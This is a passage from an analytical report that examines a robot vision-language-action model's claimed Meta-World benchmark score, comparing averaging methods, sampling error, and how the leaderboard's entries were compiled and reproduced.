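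To find out which parts of the model matter, Islam and colleagues trained versions with different combinations of three components. The first is the uncertainty correction. The second is a decoder that adds information from the images, the robot state and the instruction to the movement once more before the final output. The third adjusts the network's internal values according to the flow time.

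| Uncertainty correction | Extra decoder | Adjustment for flow time | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 92 |
| yes | yes | no | 91 |
| yes | no | yes | 87 |
| no | yes | yes | 85 |
| yes | no | no | 81 |
| no | yes | no | 77 |
| no | no | yes | 72 |

Removing the uncertainty correction from the full model lowers its score by seven points, removing the decoder lowers it by five, and removing the adjustment for flow time lowers it by only one. The paper doesn't name the benchmark for this comparison, but the full model's 92% matches its average on LIBERO (92.5%) rather than its average on Meta-World. Each component's contribution on Meta-World is therefore unknown.

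The benefit of the correction also depends heavily on its settings. The success rate on LIBERO was 85% with either no correction or two rounds of it, 92% with three rounds, and 88% with five. When Islam and colleagues raised the weight of the uncertainty term from 0.001 to 0.05, the rate fell to 79%. If they chose the best settings by looking at results on the test tasks, the final score is probably a little too high.

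### Why small models do well on Meta-World

Among these models, larger ones do not tend to score higher. *Evo-1* reports 47.9 for π0, with 3.5 billion parameters, 68.2 for a version of SmolVLA with 2.25 billion, and 80.6 for Evo-1, with 0.77 billion. SUREFlow is less than a quarter of Evo-1's size and scored higher still. But small models can also score poorly: TinyVLA-H, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored only 31.6. *Evo-1* takes its competitors' scores from other publications, so differences in training could account for part of the gap.

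The most likely reason is that the test requires little of what a large model knows. A backbone with many billions of parameters can recognize more objects and understand more ways of phrasing a request, but neither ability is much use on MT50, because the objects and instructions are familiar from training. Extensive training on data from other robots doesn't seem necessary either. Evo-1 was not trained on any robot data before it learned the benchmark's tasks, whereas π0 was.

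The movements are also simple, since the gripper never has to turn, and the policy can learn them from consistent demonstrations. *MambaAct* found that a much smaller action head was enough on LIBERO, which also tests models on a fixed set of simulated tasks. *TurboVLA* reports a 97.7% success rate on LIBERO for a model with only 0.2 billion parameters.

Small models are usually faster as well, but this doesn't help them on Meta-World, because the simulator waits for the next command. On a real robot, the scene can change while the model is computing. Evo-1's developers measured 16.4 runs per second and 2.3 gigabytes of memory for their model on an RTX 4090D graphics card, compared with 11.5 runs per second and 17.9 gigabytes for π0.

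Maxwell's size, about a billion parameters, is therefore normal for a model that scores high on this test. Zhao presents it as a distinguishing feature, and it does distinguish Maxwell from π0, but not from FabriVLA, Evo-1 or SUREFlow.

### What is known about Maxwell

Zhao also reports that Maxwell can run on a single card and that its developers designed it for edge devices, meaning computers on or near the robot. Both claims are plausible, since a billion parameters take up about two gigabytes at two bytes each, a common format. But running on one card is not unusual. Evo-1's developers ran OpenVLA, which has seven billion parameters, on a single RTX 4090D. To judge how well Maxwell suits a computer on a robot, one would need to know its speed, its memory use and the device on which its developers measured them. For comparison, *TurboVLA* reports 31.2 milliseconds per run and 0.9 gigabytes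 of memory on an RTX 4090.

Zhao also writes that Maxwell can do more than 200 tasks, and that it did the ones in the demonstrations without additional fine-tuning (further training for a particular task). Meta-World and the part of LIBERO on which the team tested Maxwell account for 90 tasks. The article doesn't list the others or specify whether all of the tasks were in the training data. If they were, the claim means that one model learned many tasks, which is useful but different from doing a task it wasn't trained on.

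The institute doesn't appear to have published a paper, code or weights for Maxwell. The article contains no link to a repository. It credits its picture to GitHub, a site where developers share code, but the picture probably shows the ranking, since the caption says only that Maxwell ranks near the top. Evo-1's developers, by contrast, released their code, training data and weights, and Islam and colleagues released SUREFlow's code.

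Maxwell's architecture therefore remains undisclosed, including whether it has a pretrained backbone and whether it produces movements by flow matching, direct regression or some other method. Several rivals of similar size combine an InternVL backbone with flow matching, but that is not evidence that Maxwell does. It is also unclear what input the model receives. Zhao writes that the tasks require it to recognize how objects and targets are positioned relative to each other, but does not say whether it uses camera images alone or also receives the objects' exact coordinates, which would make the tasks much easier.

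Zhao also doesn't say how many demonstrations Maxwell was trained on, where they came from, or whether the model learned from other robot data first. A model trained on 500 demonstrations per task would have a considerable advantage over one trained on 50, so a reader comparing their scores could mistake the effect of more data for the effect of a better design.

Maxwell's developers haven't published the number of training steps, the order in which they trained the parts of the model, or how they chose the version to test. It would be especially useful to know whether the same weights produced the results on both Meta-World and LIBERO. Evo-1's developers trained their model separately for each benchmark, whereas Zhao describes Maxwell as a single model that combines many skills. If that means one set of weights for both tests, Maxwell had to learn more than a model trained only for Meta-World,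 which would make its score of 91.9 more impressive.

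## How the 91.9 is calculated and how firm the first place is

Maxwell succeeded in 2,305 of 2,500 episodes, which is 92.20%, but its announced score is 91.90. The two figures come from averaging the same results in different ways. The choice of method changes Maxwell's score by 0.3 points and SUREFlow's by almost five, which is enough to change the order at the top.

### Two averages

The pooled success rate *P* is the number of successful episodes divided by the number of all episodes. The tier average *T* takes two steps. It starts with the success rates in the easy, medium, hard and very hard tiers (*E*, *M*, *H* and *V*), and then takes their plain mean:

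*T* = (*E* + *M* + *H* + *V*) / 4

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MorphAct*, define their Meta-World average in this way and give the usual tier sizes of 28, 11, 6 and 5 tasks. If every task has the same number of episodes, the pooled rate depends on the same four numbers, but with different weights:

*P* = (28*E* + 11*M* + 6*H* + 5*V*) / 50 = 0.56*E* + 0.22*M* + 0.12*H* + 0.10*V*

The easy tier therefore has 56% of the weight in the pooled rate but only 25% in the tier average. The table shows the resulting weight of a single task, and the effect of a single failed episode if each task has 50 episodes.

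| Tier | Tasks | Weight of one task in the tier average | Weight of one task in the pooled rate | Points lost in the tier average per failed episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 28 | 0.89% | 2% | 0.018 |
| Medium | 11 | 2.27% | 2% | 0.045 |
| Hard | 6 | 4.17% | 2% | 0.083 |
| Very hard | 5 | 5.00% | 2% | 0.100 |

In the tier average, one very hard task counts 5.6 times as much as one easy task (28 divided by 5). Always failing to pull an object with a stick lowers the average by five points, compared with less than one point for always failing to turn a dial. Either failure lowers the pooled rate by two points.

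The 91.90% is almost certainly the average of Maxwell's success rates on the four tiers, although Zhao calls it an overall success rate, which sounds like the pooled rate. A pooled rate of 91.90% would require 2,297.5 successes, and the article reports 2,305. The article also compares Maxwell with the ranked models by their average over the four tiers. The published totals are compatible with a tier average of 91.90%. Maxwell failed 195 times, 13 of them on hard tasks. If the other 182 failures had all been on very hard tasks, its tier average would be 80.7%, and if they had all been on easy tasks, it would be 95.7%.

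### Working out the missing tiers

Zhao gives a success rate for only one tier, but the two averages together narrow down the other three. The calculation assumes 50 episodes per task. This fits the published totals, but the team may not always divide its episodes evenly. Its LIBERO test had 1,693 episodes, which can't be split equally among its 40 tasks.

Let *e*, *m* and *v* be the numbers of failures on easy, medium and very hard tasks. The first condition is that they add up to 182:

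*e* + *m* + *v* = 182

The second comes from the tier average. An average success rate of 91.90% means that the four failure rates add up to 4 × 8.10% = 32.40%. The hard tier accounts for 4.33% of this, which leaves 28.07% for the other three:

*e*/1400 + *m*/550 + *v*/250 = 0.2807

Two equations can't determine three unknowns, but they limit the possible values. At one extreme, Maxwell would have failed about 136 times on medium tasks and never on very hard ones. At the other, it would have failed about 46 times on very hard tasks and never on medium ones. Its success rate was therefore between about 90% and 97% on easy tasks, 75% and 100% on medium ones, and 82% and 100% on very hard ones.

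The numbers of failures must be whole, so the second decimal place of the 91.90 narrows these ranges further. Only 15 combinations give an average that rounds to 91.90, one for each whole *v* from 15 to 29, with *m* = 137 − 3*v* and *e* = 45 + 2*v*. The table shows the first, middle and last of them.

| Failures on very hard tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard (published) | Very hard | Tier average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
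| 15 | 94.6% | 83.3% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 91.90 |
| 22 | 93.6% | 87.1% | 95.7% | 91.2% | 91.90 |
| 29 | 92.6% | 90.9% | 95.7% | 88.4% | 91.90 |

If the developers cut off the third decimal instead of rounding it, *v* would be between 22 and 37, and the very hard rate could be as low as 85.2%. Hard is Maxwell's best tier in all of these cases, so the only tier rate given in the announcement is probably the highest of the four.

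The hard tier, whose six tasks include putting a nut on a peg and pushing an object backwards, is also why Maxwell is in first place. Maxwell's success rate on these tasks is 95.67%, while Zhong and colleagues list 86.7% for FabriVLA and 88.3% for their own Evo-World. Each tier makes up a quarter of the average, so the nine-point gap between Maxwell and FabriVLA adds 2.2 points to Maxwell's lead, more than the 1.9 points by which it leads FabriVLA overall. Over the other three tiers, Maxwell averaged 90.6%, behind FabriVLA at 91.1% and Evo-World at 92.1%. This comparison uses only the published figures and needs no assumption about the number of episodes per task.

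### A different order

Islam and colleagues report success rates for SUREFlow of 97.8% on easy tasks, 93.5% on medium, 86.1% on hard and 75.9% on very hard ones. The plain mean is 88.3, the score that the press reports gave for it. With the usual tier sizes, the pooled rate is much higher:

*P* = 0.56 × 97.8 + 0.22 × 93.5 + 0.12 × 86.1 + 0.10 × 75.9 = 93.3

That is 1.1 points above Maxwell's 92.2. SUREFlow fails in almost a quarter of episodes on the five very hard tasks, which lowers its tier average by six points but its pooled rate by only 2.4. It is stronger on the easy and medium tasks, which make up 39 of the 50.

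The next table shows the same calculation for other models. The tier rates for Evo-World, FabriVLA and Evo-1 come from Zhong and colleagues, and those for SUREFlow and Mamba Policy come from Islam and colleagues. All the pooled rates except Maxwell's were recalculated from rounded figures.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Very hard | Tier average | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell | not published | not published | 95.7 | not published | 91.9 | 92.2 |
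| Evo-World | 93.2 | 89.1 | 88.3 | 94.0 | 91.1 | 91.8 |
| FabriVLA | 95.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| SUREFlow | 97.8 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 75.9 | 88.3 | 93.3 |
| Evo-1 | 89.2 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 79.2 | 80.6 | 84.0 |
| Mamba Policy | 95.4 | 92.2 | 48.3 | 71.2 | 76.8 | 86.6 |

SUREFlow moves from fourth place to first, and FabriVLA and Evo-World swap places, as do Evo-1 and Mamba Policy. The top four models are within 1.5 points of one another in the pooled rate and within 3.6 points in the tier average.

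The recalculation for SUREFlow depends on the sizes of its tiers, which Islam and colleagues don't state. Some researchers put only five tasks in the hard tier, for a total of 49. SUREFlow's pooled rate would then be 93.4, so this makes little difference. Islam and colleagues' table also mixes different kinds of average, which is a larger problem. For DP3, an older model, it gives tier rates of 90.9, 61.6, 31.7 and 49.0 and an average of 74.4. The plain mean of those rates is 58.3 and the pooled rate would be about 73.2, so 74.4 matches neither exactly. A reader who copied it into a ranking by plain mean would put DP3 16 points too high.

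### Which average is better?

The best argument for the tier average is that many easy tasks are near-duplicates. Of the 28 easy tasks, 22 belong to just seven families, such as pressing a button or sliding a plate. Those seven families make up 44% of the weight in the pooled rate but only about 20% in the tier average. A model that handles buttons, doors and drawers well can reach a high pooled rate even if it often fails to pick things up. Strong models also succeed in well over 90% of episodes on easy tasks, so their scores there can differ little.

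Developers also have a practical reason to report a tier average, since they need one to compare a new model with FabriVLA, Evo-World and *MorphAct*, which all report it. Maxwell's developers followed this convention, and nothing suggests that they chose it because it favoured their model.

The main argument for the pooled rate is that it doesn't depend on how the tasks are grouped. The tiers come from reinforcement learning experiments and are a poor guide to which tasks are difficult for VLAs, so there is no strong reason to give a very hard task 5.6 times the weight of an easy one. The grouping also affects the score. *JevVLA* gives results for each of the 50 tasks, and the task list in the supplement to *Evo-1* shows which tier each belongs to. The success rates are 82.6% on easy tasks, 72.0% on medium, 72.3% on hard and 63.6% on very hard. The tier average is therefore 72.6, while *JevVLA*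 reports a pooled rate of 77.1. If pulling an object with a stick, where the model succeeded in 20% of episodes, counted as hard instead of very hard, the tier average would rise to 73.5. That increase of 0.9 points, with no change in the robot's behaviour, is larger than Maxwell's lead over Evo-World.

The pooled rate is easier to defend as a description of how often a model succeeds on Meta-World, and it is the metric in the Farama Foundation's rules. Its weakness is that it counts four kinds of button-pressing as four separate skills. Developers could avoid the dispute by publishing the four tier rates with the number of episodes, so that anyone could calculate both averages.

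### How much of the lead could be chance

The starting arrangements differ between episodes, and a policy that uses flow matching also starts each batch of movements from random noise. If Maxwell's developers ran the test again with new arrangements and noise, they would get a slightly different score. The sampling error measures how large such differences are likely to be.

For a tier with success rate *p* and *n* episodes, the variance of the measured rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The tier average is the sum of four rates divided by 4, so its variance is the sum of their variances divided by 16:

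Var(*T*) = [ *E*(1 − *E*)/1400 + *M*(1 − *M*)/550 + *H*(1 − *H*)/300 + *V*(1 − *V*)/250 ] / 16

With the middle reconstruction of Maxwell's tiers, the four terms in the brackets are 0.00004, 0.00020, 0.00014 and 0.00032, so the variance is about 0.000044. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.66 percentage points. A 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or 1.3 points either way, so Maxwell's underlying tier average is probably between 90.6 and 93.2. The other possible reconstructions give almost the same margin.

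The 250 episodes on very hard tasks account for 45% of the variance, and the 1,400 on easy tasks account for 6%. This is another disadvantage of the tier average, which gives a rate measured over 250 episodes the same weight as one measured over 1,400. The margin for Maxwell's pooled rate is smaller, at 1.05 points.

The variance of the difference between two models' scores is the sum of the scores' variances. If FabriVLA's developers also ran 2,500 episodes, the margin is 1.5 points for its score and 2.0 points for the difference between the models. Maxwell's lead of 1.9 points is just inside that margin. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about 6% of such comparisons. That would be fairly good evidence that Maxwell is the better model, though slightly short of the usual 5% standard.

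But FabriVLA's developers probably ran far fewer episodes. At 50 episodes per task, its four tier rates would correspond to 1,330, 485, 260 and 225 successes, and Evo-World's to 1,305, 490, 265 and 235. All eight numbers are multiples of five, which would happen by chance only about once in 390,000 cases. Running 10 episodes per task would explain the pattern, because converting those results to 50 episodes multiplies each success count by five. FabriVLA's 86.7% on hard tasks, for example, would be 52 out of 60. This is an inference from rounded figures, but they are hard to explain otherwise.

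The table shows how much this matters for Maxwell's lead.

| Rival | Maxwell's lead | Margin if the rival had 50 episodes per task | Margin if the rival had 10 episodes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FabriVLA | 1.9 | ±2.0 | ±3.6 |
| Evo-World | 0.8 | ±1.9 | ±3.3 |

With 10 episodes per task, equally good models would show a gap as large as the one between Maxwell and FabriVLA in about 31% of comparisons, and as large as the one between Maxwell and Evo-World in about 64%. The lead over Evo-World is therefore almost no evidence of which model is better. Even the lead of more than seven points on the hard tasks is only borderline evidence, because Evo-World's success rate there would come from only 60 episodes, seven of them failures.

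Maxwell leads SUREFlow by 3.6 points in the tier average but trails it by 1.1 points in the pooled rate. If SUREFlow was tested on 50 episodes per task, the margins of error for these differences are 2.2 and 1.4 points respectively, so the data support Maxwell's lead but not SUREFlow's. SUREFlow's number of episodes is uncertain, however. Its 75.9% on very hard tasks can't come from a single run of 50 episodes on each of five tasks, because the nearest possible values are 75.6% and 76.0%. It could be an average over several runs.

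The formula for these margins makes two simplifications. First, it treats all tasks in a tier as equally difficult for the model. If the model always succeeds at some tasks and often fails at others, the real margin is smaller, because the tasks it always completes add no uncertainty. For a single run with JevVLA's success rates, calculating the variance task by task reduces the margin from 2.2 points to 1.8. Second, the formula treats the episodes of two models as unrelated. If both models faced the same arrangements, comparing their episodes in pairs could detect smaller differences, but this would require the results of individual episodes.

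### Training the model again

The sampling error applies to one trained model. Training is also partly random because the starting weights, the order of examples and the noise vary, so two models from the same recipe can differ in quality. Running more test episodes on one model doesn't measure that difference. To show that one recipe is better than another, developers have to train several models with each.

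Few papers on VLAs provide the necessary figures. Liu and colleagues, whose method adjusts some of a robot model's weights to the current situation, provide some of them. They report the average of three random seeds with 20 episodes per task. When they applied their method to a model called X-VLA, the three tier averages had a variance of 1.84, or a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. But with so few episodes, chance in the test alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 2 points, so the figure doesn't show how much the training contributed.

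If, for example, each model's underlying score varied between training runs with a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error on Maxwell's lead over FabriVLA would rise from 2.0 to 3.4 points, even with 2,500 episodes for both. Zhao mentions only one result for Maxwell.

Choosing which version to test can also raise a score. Developers usually save a model at several points in training, and the best stopping point varies. For Meta-World, Liu and colleagues used versions from 17,500, 20,000 and 82,000 training steps, depending on the underlying model. If a team tested ten equally good versions of Maxwell on 2,500 separate episodes each and published the best result, it would be about one point too high on average, more than Maxwell's lead over Evo-World. The developers of JevVLA avoided this problem by choosing their version on one set of episodes and reporting its score on another.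 Maxwell's developers haven't said how they chose theirs.

### What an average hides

Even an exact average is a poor guide to what a robot model can do. One example is JevVLA, which keeps the weights of π0.5 fixed and adds a small network of about 80,000 parameters to correct the movements. Its pooled success rate is 77.1%, but its success rate is within five points of that figure on only four of the 50 tasks.

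| Success rate | Easy | Medium | Hard | Very hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 90–98% | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| 50–89% | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| below 50% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 11 |

The model succeeds at least 90% of the time on more than half of the tasks, but fails more often than not on 11. Five of those 11 are in the easy tier. The model presses a handle down in 90% of episodes but pulls one up in only 14%, or 6% when it has to pull from the side. It moves the gripper to a given point in only 28%, although this requires no contact with any object. Yet it lifts an object over a wall and places it on the other side, a task rated very hard, in 98% of episodes.

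Improvements can be just as uneven. The added network raised the number of successes from 1,896 to 1,928, a gain of 1.3 percentage points. Of the 32 additional successes, 21 came from putting a basketball in a hoop, which rose from 14 to 35 out of 50. Of the other 49 tasks, 17 improved, 24 stayed the same and eight got worse, including opening a tap, which fell from 100% to 84%.

A model with a lower average can also be the better choice for a particular job. *JevVLA* compares its method with another way of correcting π0.5, a linear probe, which uses a simple formula to estimate from the model's internal values how well an attempt is going. The probe succeeded only 1,839 times in total, but it pulled the coffee cup away from the machine in 37 of 50 episodes, compared with 20 for JevVLA. On locking a door, the probe succeeded 16 times and JevVLA 45 times.

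Maxwell's average is much higher, so its results can't vary as much overall, but 195 failures still leave room for serious weaknesses. The score would be 91.9 whether the failures were spread evenly, at about four in 50 attempts per task, or concentrated in a few tasks. The reconstruction puts between 50 and 92 failures in the medium tier, enough for Maxwell to fail every attempt at one task, such as hammering in a nail. The 75 to 103 failures on easy tasks are enough for it to do the same on at least one of those.

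## How the ranking was compiled and whether its entries are comparable

Evo-SOTA is probably a collection of scores from research papers, not a competition in which one organizer tests every model. Some scores come from teams that tested a rival's model to compare it with their own. Training data and test settings differ from paper to paper, and on similar benchmarks a single wrong setting has changed a score by more than 50 points.

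### The ranking and its keeper

Zhao's article doesn't say who maintains Evo-SOTA or how results are added to it, and it doesn't mention any reruns. The maintainer is most likely MINT-SJTU, the research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University behind Evo-1. In March 2026, the group's GitHub page listed a website for collecting "VLA SOTA results" (SOTA means state of the art, the best result so far). The page also listed Evo-0, Evo-1 and Evo-RL, so the name Evo-SOTA would fit. But it listed other people's projects too, such as a video editor, so the group may not own the website.

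If the group behind Evo-1 maintains the ranking, it is also a competitor. Evo-World, which scored 0.8 points below Maxwell, probably comes from that group, because researchers named Zhong and Du worked on both Evo-World and Evo-1. A maintainer who only copies published numbers has little room to favour one model, but still decides which papers to include.

The keeper appears to have copied the scores from the models' papers. The 90.0 for FabriVLA and the 88.3 for SUREFlow match their papers exactly. If the keeper had run the models again, chance alone would probably have shifted both scores by a few tenths of a point or more.

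Maxwell may not be in the ranking. Zhao writes that it came first in a comparison of Meta-World results and that its average exceeded those of the models listed on Evo-SOTA, which would be an odd way to describe a model on that list. However, the caption of the article's picture says that Maxwell ranks near the top, which suggests that it is listed. Even if it is, someone probably just entered the developers' own number.

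### Whether the big laboratories "take part"

According to Naked Science, leading teams from Physical Intelligence, Google DeepMind and other institutions take part in the testing. Yeniçağ more cautiously writes that systems from these institutions feature in the evaluation. Zhao writes only that the ranking brings together results for models associated with them.

All eight institutions could be in the ranking because of published scores, even if none of them entered a model. The comparison table in *ALAM* alone contains a possible match for each institution.

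| Institution | Possible entry | Meta-World score |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | π0 with ALAM | 85.0 |
| Carnegie Mellon, Cambridge | Evo-1 | 80.6 |
| Meituan | RoboTron-Mani | 77.7 |
| Physical Intelligence | π0 | 47.9 |
| Google DeepMind | RT-2 | 39.2 |
| MIT, Toyota Research Institute | Diffusion Policy | 10.5 |

These matches are guesses, since Zhao doesn't say which institution goes with which model, but they show how loose the association can be. Most of the researchers behind *Evo-1* work in Shanghai, with only one at Carnegie Mellon and one at Cambridge. Diffusion Policy is a general imitation learning method from 2023 that researchers at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute helped develop.

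A note in *ALAM* attributes RT-2's score of 39.2 to the paper on PAD, another model in the same table, not to Google DeepMind. The table lists this RT-2 with seven billion parameters, whereas the main versions Google DeepMind described in 2023 had 12 and 55 billion. Google DeepMind never released their weights, so the PAD team probably built and trained its own imitation of RT-2.

The origin of π0's 47.9 is less clear. *ALAM* gives no source for it, but the same average appeared earlier in the Evo-1 paper, which took its competitors' scores from other publications. The score probably comes from Hugging Face's 2025 comparison of π0 with its own model, SmolVLA. Both models' success rates are consistent with a test of 10 episodes per task. π0's rates of 71.8%, 48.2%, 41.7% and 30.0% in the four tiers correspond to 201 of 280 episodes, 53 of 110, 25 of 60 and 15 of 50.

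Physical Intelligence released π0's weights, so other teams can train the model on Meta-World demonstrations, but the result depends on their training as well as on the model. π0's four rates combine to 294 successes in 500 episodes, or 58.8%. In the JevVLA experiments, the unmodified π0.5 succeeded in 1,896 of 2,500 episodes, or 75.8%. Part of that difference is presumably because π0.5 is newer, but the two teams also trained and tested separately.

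Researchers test other people's models to put their own results in context, but they usually have less time and incentive to find the best settings for a rival's model than for their own. Maxwell's 44-point lead over π0 is therefore weak evidence that the institute has overtaken Physical Intelligence. Its lead over FabriVLA is more informative because FabriVLA's developers, unlike π0's, reported their model's score themselves.

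### Matching the training

Two models should learn from the same demonstrations if their scores are used to compare their designs. The number of Meta-World demonstrations is often similar across models. Evo-1 was trained on 50 per task, and AnolisVLA on an average of 40. The models differ more in what they learned before that training.

*ALAM* is an example. Its developers, some of them at Alibaba's mapping company Amap, first trained a network on videos from 11 sources, mostly of real robots, without any record of the commands the robots received. This took about four days on 128 graphics processors. The network describes the change between two video frames as a list of numbers. Training encourages the numbers for the change from the first frame to the third to equal the sum of those for first to second and second to third. It also encourages the numbers to switch signs when a change is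 played backwards. A policy based on π0 then learns to predict these changes along with the robot's movements.

Maxwell scored 85.0 on Meta-World, which its developers present as a rise from 47.9. But the 47.9 probably comes from another team's version of π0, so the 37-point difference may reflect differences in ordinary training as well as the benefit of the videos.

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *LA4VLA*. They cut existing robot demonstrations into 33,000 short movements, such as grasping or lifting, and paired each with a written description. They removed the images so that the model would have to connect words with movements. Their one-billion-parameter model scored 87.5% on Meta-World after pretraining on a mixture of these examples and ordinary demonstrations, and 17.8 points lower without pretraining.

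That 17.8-point gain is better evidence than the 37 points for ALAM because it comes from one team training one model in two ways. However, the starting point was fairly weak. The version without pretraining scored 69.7%, while Evo-1, from largely the same group, reached 80.6% without any pretraining on robot data, so the gain over Evo-1 is only about seven points.

A model's score also depends on how its developers choose which version to report. The user zuoxingdong trained Evo-1 for LIBERO with LeRobot, used LIBERO itself to test versions saved after 10,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 70,000 steps, and published the one with the best result as *EVO1 · LIBERO (Stage 2, 70k)*. zuoxingdong explains this in the model's description, but a ranking would show only the best score, next to scores from teams that may have tested a single version.

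### Matching the test

The same model can get different scores from different test programs. The number of episodes per task varies between 10 and 50, and LeRobot's sample configuration stops an episode after 400 commands instead of 500. SUREFlow receives images from two cameras, while LeRobot's version of Meta-World supplies one. According to McLean and colleagues, undocumented changes to Meta-World itself also hinder fair comparison. The installation instructions for *Evo-1* don't specify a version of Meta-World or MuJoCo, so two people who follow them a year apart may install different versions.

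Two models can also face different starting arrangements without anyone intending it. *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines this problem in LeRobot's test program for LIBERO. There, the sequence of starting arrangements depends on when the policy finishes its episodes, so a fast policy and a slow one can get different arrangements even with identical settings. The paper's audit covers LIBERO, so it doesn't show whether LeRobot's version of Meta-World has the same fault.

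The procedure in *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026) leaves similar gaps. Its evaluation on CALVIN, another simulated test, was set to run 405 episodes, but the files commonly contain 408 to 416 because simulators running in parallel can finish at the same moment. The command also didn't fix the random seed, the number that makes a simulator's random choices repeatable. The few extra episodes hardly matter in themselves, but stopping a parallel test after a certain number of completed episodes can favour successes, which end early, over failures, which run until the time limit.

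Mistakes in converting numbers are often the most damaging. Developers usually rescale the demonstrated movements before training, and the test program has to convert the model's output back. *E0* (2025) compares two ways of rescaling for the same kind of model. The model succeeded in an average of 7.6% of LIBERO episodes with rescaling by mean and standard deviation, and 84.3% with rescaling by quantiles, which set the range according to how the values are distributed. On the group of tasks that vary the objects, the rate rose from zero to 95.8%. A team that tried only the first method on a rival's model would have concluded that the model barely worked.

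Some settings that apply only when a model runs affect its score. The description of *Evo-1 · RoboTwin Checkpoint*, a version of Evo-1 for a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, lists three. The installation instructions for *Evo-1* warn that leaving out a software library that speeds up the attention calculation may lower the success rate or make the robot's movements unstable.

### Running published models again

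The best evidence of how much such details matter comes from *vla-eval* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at the South Korean company MAUM.AI, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and Seoul National University built common test software for VLAs and used it to check published results.

Each benchmark normally needs its own installation. LIBERO, for example, requires version 3.8 of the programming language Python, while ManiSkill2 requires version 3.10. The common software puts each benchmark into a container, a sealed package with the right version of every program. The model runs separately, receives observations from the container and sends movements back. Developers therefore connect each model and each benchmark to the software only once. The six models and 14 benchmarks that it supports need 20 connections instead of 84.

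The software also runs many copies of a simulator at once. With 50 copies of LIBERO, a 2,000-episode test took about 18 minutes instead of 14 hours, so it is much easier to run enough episodes for a precise score.

Choi and colleagues tested six published models on up to three benchmarks, depending on which weights were public. The CALVIN score is the average number of tasks, out of five, that a model completes in a row.

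| Benchmark | Model | Published score | Score in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (%) | OpenVLA | 76.5 | 76.2 |
| LIBERO (%) | π0.5 | 96.9 | 97.7 |
| LIBERO (%) | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| LIBERO (%) | GR00T N1.6 | 97.0 | 94.9 |
| LIBERO (%) | DB-CogACT | 94.9 | 94.7 |
| LIBERO (%) | X-VLA | 98.1 | 97.4 |
| CALVIN | DB-CogACT | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| CALVIN | X-VLA | 4.43 | 4.30 |
| SimplerEnv (%) | GR00T N1.6 | 67.7 | 59.7 |
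| SimplerEnv (%) | DB-CogACT | 69.5 | 63.5 |
| SimplerEnv (%) | X-VLA | 95.8 | 94.8 |

Most of the reproduced scores were close to the published ones. On LIBERO, five of the six models came within a point of the original result, and the sixth, GR00T N1.6, used weights from the user community instead of its developers. This is a reason not to dismiss scores, including Maxwell's, just because a model's developers reported them.

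Still, 10 of the 11 new scores are lower than the published ones. If a rerun were equally likely to score higher or lower, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Developers may tend to publish their better runs, or the reruns may still have differed from the originals in some details. The differences on LIBERO are small, but most are either about as large as Maxwell's lead over Evo-World or about half as large.

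Getting this close took considerable work, because the papers often left out settings that the models needed:

- X-VLA needs information about the robot's own position from a particular source. With the wrong one, its success rate on LIBERO fell from 97.8% to 42%.
- Some models output a position to move to, and others a change from the current position. Both are lists of seven numbers and look alike, but confusing them gives a success rate of zero.
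- OpenVLA-OFT needs a particular way of converting rotations. A different convention lowered its success rate from 95% to 56% on LIBERO's long tasks, and from 97% to 83% on another group.
- OpenVLA's test program crops the edges of each image, which its paper doesn't mention. Leaving this out costs about three points.
- GR00T expects the position of the robot's hand, which the official version of SimplerEnv doesn't supply. Without it, the score dropped to zero.

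Choi and colleagues found each of these mistakes only by comparing intermediate values in their own program with those in the original code. Some of the mistakes could not happen on Meta-World, because its commands never rotate the gripper. Errors in image cropping or in the robot's own position could still happen there, and a cropping error alone could lower a score by more than Maxwell's lead over FabriVLA.

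The study's second part is a leaderboard of 657 published results on 17 benchmarks. An AI agent, Claude Code, went through 1,704 papers and extracted the scores, and a person reviewed every entry. Choi and colleagues defined a standard procedure for each benchmark, including the tasks and the type of average, to make the scores more comparable, but they did not independently verify the results. Ai2 warns on the leaderboard's website that the leaderboard is largely maintained by AI and may contain errors.

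Meta-World is not among the 14 benchmarks that the software can run, so the study doesn't independently test Maxwell, FabriVLA or any other model on MT50. Its results for LIBERO, Maxwell's second test, do allow a comparison. Choi and colleagues ran 50 episodes on each of the 40 tasks, or 2,000 in total, while Zhao reports 1,693 episodes for Maxwell and doesn't explain the number.

Of the more than 509 models on the leaderboard, 81% have a result on only one benchmark and 6% have results on three or more. Maxwell's developers reported results on two.

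### Results since September and outside the ranking

Among the later results, Evo-World's 91.1 in October came closest to Maxwell's score. The 87.5 from Lin and colleagues and the 85.0 in *ALAM* would rank below SUREFlow, if all these scores are averages of the same kind. Several teams are now within a few points of one another, so any new paper could change first place. The list can easily be out of date because someone has to add each result.

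Evo-SOTA also covers only VLAs, so it leaves out reinforcement learning algorithms. The ones that McLean and colleagues compared scored well below Maxwell on MT50, though more recent ones may do better. A direct comparison would mean little anyway, because these algorithms receive the objects' exact positions but no demonstrations.

The hand-written programs that produce the demonstrations may well do better than any model in the ranking, but each handles only one task and none has to interpret an image or an instruction. Maxwell's 91.9 is therefore a record for a certain kind of model under certain conditions. It may not be the highest success rate any program has achieved on these tasks.

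### Reproducing the score

The public files for *Evo-1* show what an outsider needs to check a Meta-World score. The procedure has five steps:

1. Download the trained weights and the code that runs the model.
2. Install the simulator, ideally in the version that the developers used.
3. Start the model in one program and the 50 tasks in another, with the same cameras, instructions, rescaling and step limit as in the original test.
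4. Run all the episodes and save the result of each.
5. Calculate the average in the same way as the developers and compare it with their score.

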